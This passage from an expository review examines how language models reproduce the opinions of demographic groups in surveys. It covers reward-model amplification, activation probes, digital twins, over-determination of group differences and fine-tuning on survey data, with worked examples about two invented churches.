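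Part of the cause may be the way developers teach a model which replies people like. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer reply 1 to reply 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose the two replies are "support" and "oppose", and 60% of raters prefer "support". The reward model then scores "support" higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer trains the assistant to earn high scores. If it answers "support" with probability p, its average score is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂, which is highest when p = 1. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards answering "support" every time, even though the raters were split 60/40. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect.

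Reward models favour some groups' opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Naming a different group in the prompt did not steer them away from these preferences.

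The ranking may only reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, as with the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested. People on low incomes also came out near the top, and people with strong ideologies near the bottom.

The examples used in post-training also matter. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They used these questions to build 11 training sets, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then trained three base models on these sets in five ways. All five began with copying example answers, and some then added training on pairs of better and worse answers, training with rewards for the model's own answers, or both.

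When most of the answers in a training set came from one group, the model favoured that group by more than its share of the examples. This happened with every route when the models were asked reworded versions of questions from the training. The amplification remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it wasn't just a result of counting only each model's most likely answer. Counting that way would produce amplification automatically, because a model that gives one side a 60% probability on every question would always count as agreeing with that side. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the proportions in the training set.

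Training routes that ended with rewards for the model's own answers amplified least. Training on pairs of answers was also poor at undoing an existing preference. A model that already favoured one party still did after this training on a balanced set, whereas copying balanced examples removed the preference. But the training sets contained only each group's majority answer, so the experiment can't show what happens to minorities within a group.

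Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that post-training selects a single assistant character from the many that a base model can imitate. When a user asks for an answer from an Orrin member, the assistant plays that member, so the same character is behind every simulated member. The assistant would still write good percentages, because giving accurate information is part of its role. The researchers acknowledge that post-training might simply concentrate probability on fewer answers, without involving a character at all, and their results don't separate the two explanations.

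### Listing several views but choosing one

When a user asks an open question about the Orrin Fellowship, an assistant may describe both supporters and opponents. If the user asks for a one-word answer, it says "support". A 60/40 split can then appear only in the probability of that word, which the user never sees.

Post-training probably widens the difference. A reply that fairly describes both positions may please raters on either side, so an assistant trained on their ratings may learn to write such replies. It can't do this when the format permits only one word.

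If a model has learned both positions, writing them down first might help it choose a better answer. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, using 100 real participants in the World Values Survey and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. For each of a person's traits, such as sex or education, the model wrote five claims about the question and summarised where the claims agreed and conflicted. It then used the summaries to choose an answer for that person.

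One man with a mid-level education, born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. In its claims about men, the model wrote that boys benefit more because of society's expectations, while in its claims about education it favoured equality. It had produced an argument for the man's real answer, but it chose "disagree". Without the claims, it had chosen "strongly disagree".

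Writing the claims first made the chosen answers more varied. In five of the nine combinations of model and topic, it brought their distribution closer to people's than asking directly did. It didn't make the predictions for individuals reliably more accurate, and no method did much better than chance.

On half the questions, though, the models produced claims on only one side, whichever trait the prompt named. When asked whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public places, they always wrote claims in favour. The fourth view can explain the answer about university, where the model wrote down the opposing position but gave an answer that didn't reflect it. On surveillance, the model may not have learned the opposing position, or post-training may have suppressed it in open text as well.

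### Reading opinions from inside the network

The model could misreport what it has learned when it states percentages, just as it can when it chooses answers, because both are text it generates. Some researchers therefore study the model's *activations* instead of its output. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes a token. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as how a group answered a survey question.

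Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, used probes to estimate the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The probes matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to the last step of the network, which converts activations into token probabilities. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Altering these features moved the model's answers towards or away from the groups' real answers.

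Other studies offer similar evidence. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained only on politicians' ideology could estimate the political slant of a news outlet that the model was imitating, and adjusting the relevant parts of the network made its text more liberal or conservative. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses activations to predict voters' preferences, with results that vary by party, country and model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes the same gap on factual questions, where probes often find the correct answer when the model chooses a wrong one.

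A probe can find information that the model hardly uses. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested for this in Mistral-7B, a small base model, with 169 groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani measured how differently each pair of groups had answered Pew's surveys, then how far apart the model's activations were when a prompt named each of those groups. If the model represents the groups' opinions well, groups that answer differently should have activations that are far apart.

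The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63 in the best places in the network, after a correction for having searched more than 1,000 places. The map was good for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but poor for groups defined by race and religion, where the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32.

The model's answers barely reflected this map. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed the model's predictions by about 0.004, while their average error was about 0.37. The change was under 2% of the error, or 3.9% in a post-trained version of the model. In one case, two age groups differed by 11 points in the survey but by only 1.7 points in the model's answers. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. This affected the answers most clearly for groups defined by race and ideology, for which the internal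 map was among the weakest.

Robbani found that identity had almost no effect on the models' answers, but that result may depend on reading the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. When Grief-Albert and colleagues let models reply in their own words, base models reproduced about 70% of the differences between groups.

Robbani also compared a probe with a prediction that ignored the group altogether. It used the average answer that the other groups had given to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the distances from the survey were:

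| | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The probe outperformed the model by 30%, but the average that ignored the group outperformed the probe by a larger margin. When Robbani ranked the groups on each question by how they were likely to answer, the probe's ranking barely correlated with the real one (0.02 to 0.07, where a perfect method could have reached about 0.8). The ranking from the model's own answers was slightly better, at 0.06 to 0.11.

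So the probe had mostly recovered which answers are popular with people in general. Some of that information may have come from the survey data Robbani used to fit the probe rather than from the model. The larger improvement that Jahanparast and colleagues report might partly have the same source, although their experiments with features for particular groups suggest that this doesn't fully explain it.

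### Recalled polls and cautious guesses

A model may write accurate percentages because it has read them. Pew publishes its results and newspapers report them, so phrases such as "62% of Republicans" are common on the web. The percentages would then come from text about the group, as the second view holds, and would not be evidence that the model had learned how members think. That hardly matters to a user who only wants the figure, if the poll is recent. But Grief-Albert and colleagues used a survey from 2019 and models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, and they can't tell which year's opinions the models were reporting.

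Meister and colleagues have some evidence on whether models recall published poll results. They collected their own book ratings, asking 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, so no published poll could have given a model the percentages for Democrats or Republicans. Naming the group helped the models less with books than with Pew's questions about politics and society, as we would expect if the models relied on recall. But people who tried to guess the groups' answers showed the same pattern, so it may be easier to infer someone's politics from their party than to infer their taste in books. The comparison also used the 30-answer replies, so it tests stated percentages only indirectly.

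The other suspicion is that a model with little idea of the answer writes something close to an even split, which is rarely very wrong. This could explain the result for Olmo 3 7B, whose percentages after post-training were slightly worse than an even split (0.285 against 0.271). But Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than an even split, at 0.142, so it must have learned something about how Americans divide on these questions, whether from polls or from people's own writing.

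An even split is a weak baseline, however. A model could give the national figures for every group and score well wherever the groups hardly differ, and Robbani's result shows how accurate such a prediction can be. On the questions about American society and books, GPT-4's estimates were closer to the real percentages than people's guesses were (0.204 away, compared with 0.250). Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

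One result counts against treating stated percentages as the better record of what a model has learned. Liu and colleagues tested six models on everyday culture, such as food and celebrations, in 11 countries and regions. If stated percentages reflect knowledge, they should match opinion best in the countries whose culture the model knows best. Sampled distributions followed this pattern more closely than stated ones in 9 of 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the study covered few places and its prompts for opinions named no country.

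Percentages can also depend on how the question is worded. Both Liu and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues normally took a post-trained model's percentages from a single reply at the lowest temperature, so their results don't show how much rephrasing the question would change the figures. To be consistent, a model that writes 60/40 when asked about opening the shops should write 40/60 when asked about keeping the day free of trade.

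A stricter test would use a new survey. A researcher could poll Orrin and Tarn members, keep the results unpublished, and ask a model in several wordings to estimate the percentages for each church. To show that it has learned how opinion divides within these churches, the model's estimates would have to be closer to the new results than an even split, the national figures and the last published poll are. They would also have to show correctly which church has more support. If the model met these conditions but still answered "support" every time it was asked to respond as a member of either church, its sampled answers would not reflect the range of opinion it had learned.

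## Whether the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of opinion in the group

A fair test of the first view's prediction about spread needs survey data on many questions and groups, because a model can match one group on one question by luck.

### The first large comparison

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, and measured how far these probabilities were from the distribution of people's answers.

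Because most of the questions had ordered options, they used the Wasserstein distance W and turned it into a score:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest distance possible. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers first asked the models the questions without naming a group. On most topics, the models' answers were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are from Republicans'. Models post-trained with human ratings matched the public less closely than base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, although Americans were divided about him.

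Santurkar and colleagues then named a group by including it in the answer to an earlier survey question, including it in a short biographical reply, or telling the model to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to the named group's opinions, and all the mismatches found without naming a group remained. These models are now several generations old, but comparing a model's distribution of answers with a survey is still the standard method.

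### Why an even guess can score well

A researcher who knows nothing about the group can score well on this measure too by splitting the answers evenly. Suppose a survey asks Orrin members two questions, each with four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The table shows the scores of two rules that a researcher could follow without a model.

| | Members' answers | Every option 25% | Always the commonest answer |
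|---|---|---|---|
| Should shops open on the day of rest? | 25%, 35%, 25%, 15% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Should there be a day of rest at all? | 75%, 20%, 3%, 2% | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The even split scores much better on the contested question and worse on the other, so the ranking of two models can depend on how many contested questions the survey contains.

Something like this probably happened in OpinionQA. Of the nine models, OpenAI's small base model ada came closest to the answers of all five ideological groups of Americans, from very conservative (0.811) to very liberal (0.791). One set of answers can't express what all five groups think, but it can be fairly near all of them if it is spread almost evenly over the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that base models answer census questions this way. text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 for very conservative Americans and 0.711 for very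 liberal ones, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option would score badly on contested questions even if it always picked the group's most common answer.

A researcher can guard against this by scoring simple rules on the same questions, such as predicting an even split or the average answer of the whole survey. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with the survey average, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Robbani's probe had also done worse than a similar rule, but on a small base model. Ratto's result shows that the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

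The survey average contains no information about how groups differ. If models predict groups' answers less accurately than this average does, the differences they add between groups must introduce more error than they remove, or the models must misestimate the overall level of opinion.

### How flattening and over-determination can be the same failure

Wang and colleagues found flattening, where models make people within a group too alike, while other researchers found over-determination, where models make groups too different from each other. A model that always picks each group's most likely answer can produce both effects. So can a model that only exaggerates how common that answer is.

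Suppose that the two churches are the same size, and that 55% of Orrin members and 45% of Tarn members support opening the shops. A model supports opening them in 95% of its answers as an Orrin member and 5% of its answers as a Tarn member. As before, each answer counts as 1 for support and 0 for opposition.

| | Members | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the Orrin Fellowship | 55% | 95% |
| Support in the Tarn Assembly | 45% | 5% |
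| Support in both churches together | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within churches | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |
| Variance between churches | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |
| Share of variance explained by church | 1% | 81% |

In the model's answers, each church is 0.45 from the overall average instead of 0.05, so the variance between churches is 0.45², or 0.2025. The total variance is 0.25 in both columns, so the variance between churches rises by as much as the variance within them falls. An Orrin member reading these answers would find that almost everyone in the Fellowship agrees, and a researcher would conclude that a person's church almost determines their opinion about the shops.

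The model may have accurate information about both churches. If it assigned the two answers their true shares, 55% and 45%, as probabilities, sampling at a temperature of about 0.07 would produce them 95% and 5% of the time. Post-training can exaggerate a small majority in a similar way even when the temperature is 1.

The combined figure of 50% is exactly right, so a check against the two churches together would find no error. But within each church, 40 of every 100 answers would have to change to match its members' opinions.

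### Digital twins

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published an experiment with *digital twins*, synthetic respondents that each stand in for a particular person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of these twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

The errors were of the kind that the two churches illustrate. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, says that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew's result shows both errors in one set of synthetic respondents, but it doesn't prove that sharpened majorities caused them, since a model that had picked up a stereotype from its training corpus might make the same errors.

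*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey company Verasight, also found that the overall figures were more accurate than the results for subgroups and individuals. Donald Trump's approval rating among the twins was about four points from the real one, but the average error was roughly 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents, and errors reached 30 points for small subgroups. The model also wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump would approve of him.

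A model can misjudge many individuals and still be only four points off on the group as a whole. Suppose 60 of 100 people disapprove and 40 approve, and the model gets one in five of each wrong. It counts 12 disapprovers as approvers and eight approvers as disapprovers, which gives 44 approvers instead of 40. The model has misjudged 20 people, but the total is off by only four because most of the errors cancel out.

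Pew and Verasight both conduct surveys, so neither is a disinterested judge of a cheaper alternative, but academic work on digital twins gives little reason to discount their findings. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 164 outcomes across 19 preregistered studies, in which the researchers fixed their plans before they saw the results. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins' answers varied significantly less than people's on 94% of the outcomes.

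### Two surveys, four models and a lookup table

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured over-determination directly. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks, and 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answered each question in place of about 100 real respondents. The profiles of American respondents listed age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views.

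Each model predicted the single answer the person would choose and, in a separate prompt, gave a probability for each option.

The researchers also built predictors that used no language model. The simplest demographic one was a lookup table that finds survey respondents with similar traits and returns their most common answer. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. It got 58.9% of the American answers right. The best language model only matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table scored 38.8%, while the language models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they gave single answers.

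Exact matches are a harsh test on a ten-point scale, but no language model beat the lookup table when near misses got credit either. The models also did worse when scored on their stated probabilities, because they gave people's real answers less probability than the table did. The table had one advantage, since it was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions. Companies that need synthetic respondents don't have those answers, so they couldn't build the table. The result shows that the models add little to what demographic data can already predict, but not that a cheap alternative is always available.

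The first view also doesn't require a model to predict individuals, since a model could be wrong about each person and still reproduce how a group divides. The table shows how well the models did this on the American questions. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Over-determination is the share of variance in the model's answers that a demographic trait explains, minus the share it explains in real people's answers. Each over-determination figure is the median over combinations of question and trait.

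| | Distance, single answers | Distance, stated probabilities | Over-determination, single answers | Over-determination, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | +0.048 | +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | +0.081 | +0.104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | +0.026 | +0.026 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | +0.051 | +0.031 |

Asking models for probabilities brought the overall spread of their answers close to the spread among people, as the fourth view would predict. Over-determination stayed about the same overall and got slightly worse for both Claude models. So a model can describe how divided Americans are and still attribute too much of the division to who they are. The smallest Llama model's stated probabilities are unreliable because 57% of its replies were unusable.

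The models greatly exaggerated how much political views explain some answers. One question in the American survey was whether it is better if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models'. For confidence in the people who run banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance among people and up to 67% in a model. The share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

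These are the worst cases. Across both surveys, the median over-determination ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, excluding one set of answers that was mostly unusable. This means a typical trait explained 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variance in a model's answers than in people's. That is still a lot on questions where a trait often explains only a few percent of the variance in people's answers.

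Using a more capable model didn't reduce the exaggeration. In both surveys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the larger Llama exaggerated more than the smaller Llama when the two Llama models gave single answers.

The prompt for single answers may have contributed to the over-determination. Its instructions were to predict one specific person's answer from only a demographic profile, which encourages a best guess. If a model always gave the most common answer for each profile, the profile would explain all of the variance in its answers. The lookup table has the same fault, because it returns one answer for each kind of person. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because over-determination persisted when the models gave probabilities instead of single answers.

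### What the errors do to a decision

Companies often use synthetic respondents to decide which part of the public to target with a product or message, so Chen and colleagues worked out what a company would conclude from the models' answers. For each question and trait, they found which group had the highest share of people at the top of the scale, and how far that share was above that of the group with the lowest. They then did the same with real respondents' answers.

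When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it picked the wrong group in 50% of cases on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. Its median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The other models also exaggerated the gaps, by median factors between 1.3 and 4.7.

Chen and colleagues also counted invented divisions, which are cases where the real groups differed by 10 points or less and the model's groups differed by 25 or more. These made up 28% of Sonnet's cases on the World Values Survey, and up to 41% for other models. One question asked whether the government or people themselves should take responsibility for providing for everyone. The answers of real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while Sonnet's answers for those groups differed by 74.

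Small samples probably account for some of this. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from the complete surveys, but calculated the models' gaps from about 100 simulated people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. Even if all seven categories were really split 50/50, random samples of 14 would produce an average gap of about 36 points between the highest and the lowest. A sample of 100 real people would therefore also exaggerate the gaps and sometimes identify the wrong group. The effect is probably smaller for models because their answers vary less than people's, but a fair comparison would use equally small samples of real people.

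The largest exaggerations hold up despite this objection. Even when k groups don't differ at all, group membership in a sample of n people appears to explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For 99 people in seven categories, that is about 6%, far below the 60% to 69% on gender roles. The 74-point gap by education had a confidence interval of 60 to 86 points. The results by country are less certain, because about 90 people per question across 63 countries would be only one or two per country.

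Picking the wrong group also matters less when several groups are nearly tied. If 71% of one church and 70% of another want the shops open, a shopkeeper who advertises to the wrong one loses almost nothing. Wrongly concluding that the churches are bitterly divided over the shops would be a worse mistake.

### Why some studies find groups too alike

Other studies report that naming a group changes a model's answers too little. Robbani replaced the whole identity in a prompt, and the answers barely changed. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. But *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models reacted to every demographic field in the prompt, and warns that they can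 produce demographic differences that don't exist among people.

Ratto found that, depending on the topic, models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. This is somewhat at odds with *Necessary for What?*, where circumstances were what the models preserved.

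Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model's probabilities match the real level of support in each church, but its answers exaggerate every majority to the same degree, as sampling at a temperature of 0.4 would. The difference between the churches may then grow or shrink, depending on the real levels of support.

| Real support | Model's support | Gap between churches | Variance explained by church |
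|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 62% and 38% | rises from 10 to 25 points | rises from 1% to 6% |
| 90% and 60% | 99.6% and 73% | falls from 30 to 26 points | rises from 12% to 15% |
| 95% and 90% | 99.9% and 99.6% | falls from 5 to 0.3 points | falls from 0.9% to 0.1% |

The model's answers place churches on opposite sides of 50% further apart than they are, and churches with large majorities on the same side closer together. One model can therefore exaggerate differences on one topic and erase them on another. In the middle row, a researcher who measures the gap between the churches will correctly report that the model makes them too alike, while a researcher who measures the variance of the same answers will correctly report over-determination.

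Exaggerating majorities on a yes-or-no question can't explain reversed differences, however, because it never puts the less supportive church ahead of the more supportive one. If a large sample of a model's answers wrongly shows Tarn members as keener on opening the shops than Orrin members, either the model must have learned something false about the churches or the wording affects its answers about the two churches differently.

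The results also depend on the model. Robbani mainly tested a small base model, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models understate group differences while post-trained ones exaggerate them. Chen and colleagues tested four post-trained models, and the smallest exaggerated least when it gave single answers. But Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so knowing a model's size or training isn't enough to predict its errors.

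A model can infer more about a person's opinions from some traits than from others. The most extreme figures that Chen and colleagues report for Americans involve political views. The label "conservative" nearly answers a question about gender roles, and the training corpus must contain a great deal of text that connects the two. "Hispanic" or "Methodist" suggests no particular answer on most questions, so a model has less to exaggerate. This would fit the weak or reversed differences by religion and ethnic origin in *Necessary for What?*. However, no study here has tested the explanation by comparing traits on questions where the real differences are equally large.

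The wording of the prompt and the order of the answer options also affect the predictions. When Chen and colleagues presented the same traits of a person as a sentence instead of a list, about 9% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American survey changed. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10%, while repeating the original prompt changed only 1% to 3%. These changes are large enough to affect a comparison between two groups that differ by a few points, but too small to turn a real share of 1.5% into 67%.

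On this evidence, the first view fails its main test for the models researchers have examined. When a post-trained model chooses answers as members of a group, its answers usually vary less than the members' own answers do, and the differences between groups are often too large or too small. The probabilities that models state come much closer to the spread of opinion in a whole population, but they have some of the same faults for particular groups within it.

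### Whether related answers hang together

A survey also shows which opinions go together. Suppose the town is considering a wider main road as well as longer shopping hours, and 55% of Orrin members and 45% of Tarn members support each proposal. Suppose also that, within each church, members who support longer hours are no more or less likely than other members to support the road. The two opinions are then almost unrelated across the town, with a correlation of 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01.

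If a model turns 55% and 45% into 95% and 5% on both questions, the correlation becomes 0.45²/0.25 = 0.81. Nearly every simulated person who wants the shops open also wants the road widened. A campaigner might combine the two causes as a result, even though real residents who support one are hardly any more likely to support the other.

*Plausible but Not Valid* reports this kind of problem in synthetic respondents and calls it over-coherence. It also finds a restricted range of answers, and warns that researchers who rely on such data will be overconfident about the size of the effects they find. The example shows one way both problems can arise together, because a model that relies too heavily on a person's group will give that person the group's typical answer to every question.

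Models can also make the links between answers too weak. In the example of the three school questions, a model that answered each question as a different member of the group matched the group's percentages on all three, but its answers often contradicted each other.

Few of the studies above can detect either problem. Chen and colleagues asked each question separately, and only 7.6% of the respondents in their American sample answered more than one, so their results concern one answer at a time. Argyle and colleagues found links between GPT-3's answers that resembled those in people's answers, but they had given GPT-3 most of each person's real answers.

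A stricter test would give each synthetic respondent a demographic profile but no real opinions, ask it every question in one conversation, and count the combinations of answers. For the school questions, a faithful model would produce Builders, Savers and Doubters in equal numbers and no other combination. A model that exaggerated the largest bloc in each part of the town might produce only Builders in one neighbourhood and only Doubters in another. Every interview would be consistent, and only a comparison with a survey of each neighbourhood would show that the Savers were missing.

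## Whether survey data from the group can correct the answers

Suppose a polling firm interviews a few hundred Orrin members and uses their answers to correct a language model. The second and fourth views predict different results. If the model has learned how opinion in the Fellowship divides but expresses it badly, a modest number of interviews should fix the problem, and the improvement should carry over to questions the firm never asked. If the training corpus contains little that members wrote, the model can copy the interview answers but has little to draw on for new questions.

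The firm can use the interviews in two ways. It can train the model further on them, which is called *fine-tuning*. Or it can leave the model alone, use the interviews to estimate how wrong the model is, and subtract the error. (Mixing a model's stated and sampled distributions needs no interviews, but Liu and colleagues found that it can take the result further from people's answers.)

### Training on how groups divide

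Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. For each question and group, training pushes the model's probabilities for the options towards the shares of the group that chose them. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_k p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

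where p_k is the share of the group that chose option k and q_k is the model's probability for it. The result is 0 only when the two distributions match. If Orrin members split 60/40, a model that gives 95/5 scores 0.56 and a model that gives 50/50 scores 0.02. This target therefore punishes overconfidence, whereas training on raters' preferences can reward it.

The researchers tested the models on Pew topics they had left out of training, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers for three of the four models.

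| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B, best prompt | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Same percentage for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

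Fine-tuning reduced the distance by roughly a third to two fifths on questions the models had not trained on. A quarter of the training data gave about three quarters of the improvement. Fine-tuning also helped with groups missing from the training data. It closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted model and the resample for age groups, none of which were in SubPOP, compared with 47% for the groups that were. These results fit the fourth view. But further gains seem to require much more data, since Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much to reduce the distance to 0.07.

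The models might only have learned what survey results usually look like, which would bring their answers closer to those of every group. To check, the researchers compared the answers a model gave for one level of education with the real answers of people at another. In the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the mismatch was larger when the two levels were further apart, as it is between real people. The original model showed no such pattern, so fine-tuning had also made the answers depend on the group.

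In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) measured how far the answers of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, were from the results of Pew surveys. The average distance was 0.22 at first. Choosing a single better temperature for all the questions reduced it to 0.17, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on questions outside the training set. More than half of the improvement was therefore available from one setting that contains no information about anyone's opinions, which suggests that much of the correction is to how the model expresses its answers.

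### Questions unlike the training questions

Pew's questions resemble those of the General Social Survey in that they mostly ask Americans for an attitude and offer a few options. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, took models fine-tuned on SubPOP and tested them on an American diet survey, in which people list everything they ate the day before. The models' estimate of average energy intake was nearly 5,000 kilocalories a day, where people reported 1,766. That is an error of 181%, compared with 88% for models that had only a demographic prompt.

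The second view predicts this for unfamiliar questions, but there is another possible explanation. SubPOP trains a model to choose a letter, and the diet survey requires a list of foods with weights, so the training may have damaged the model's ability to write such a list. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the diet survey reduced the error to 7%, which was hardly better than the 8% error from assuming that people eat what they ate the previous time.

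European data show a similar limit. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how a group's result differs from it. On opinion surveys similar to those in its training data, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model, and was level with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On questions with new wording, the two Claude models were more accurate without this fine-tuning (total variation distances of 0.037 and 0.033, against 0.047; lower is better).

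An earlier version of the model did worse than the national figure on a transport operator's survey that wasn't part of its training. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 0.051, and the model's adjustments raised it to 0.062. Imam therefore added a rule that keeps the national figure when a model's adjustments don't help on a set of test questions. Imam's company sells a product based on the model and hasn't disclosed the training data, so other researchers can't reproduce these results exactly.

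Training a model on one topic seems to improve its answers on another more when the questions are closely related. When Jo trained the small Llama model on one topic at a time, it improved on nearly every other topic, and training on politics or Covid helped most with questions about trust in institutions. The training also made the model worse at a general-knowledge test. A second copy, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, began telling jokes without the punchline.

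### Training that narrows the answers further

Fine-tuning can make a model better at predicting individuals' answers while reducing the variation among its answers, making them less representative of the group. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on individual people's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions in 12 countries, then tested them on six other questions. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B, was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training raised the share of people whose answer it predicted exactly from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%, and for Nigeria it was 11%.

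Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, and giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time. Both strategies give everyone in a country the same answer to a question, so a model can score higher by leaving out minority answers. Raising the temperature to 1 didn't restore those answers, and changed only 3.7% of the model's answers overall.

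The result for Nigeria fits the second view, since much more of the spread remained in rich Western countries (70% to 87%). However, the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B showed only a slight gap between Western and other countries, which we would not expect if a shortage of Nigerian text were the cause.

The training method probably explains part of the loss. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models to reproduce people's answers from three surveys, without ranking one answer above another. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. For Orrin members this rate is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a model that always answers "support" it is 1. Before training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough examples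 all four came close to the human rate, although small training sets could leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied. The rate measures only the spread of answers, so a model that reversed the Orrin split to 40/60 would also score 0.52.

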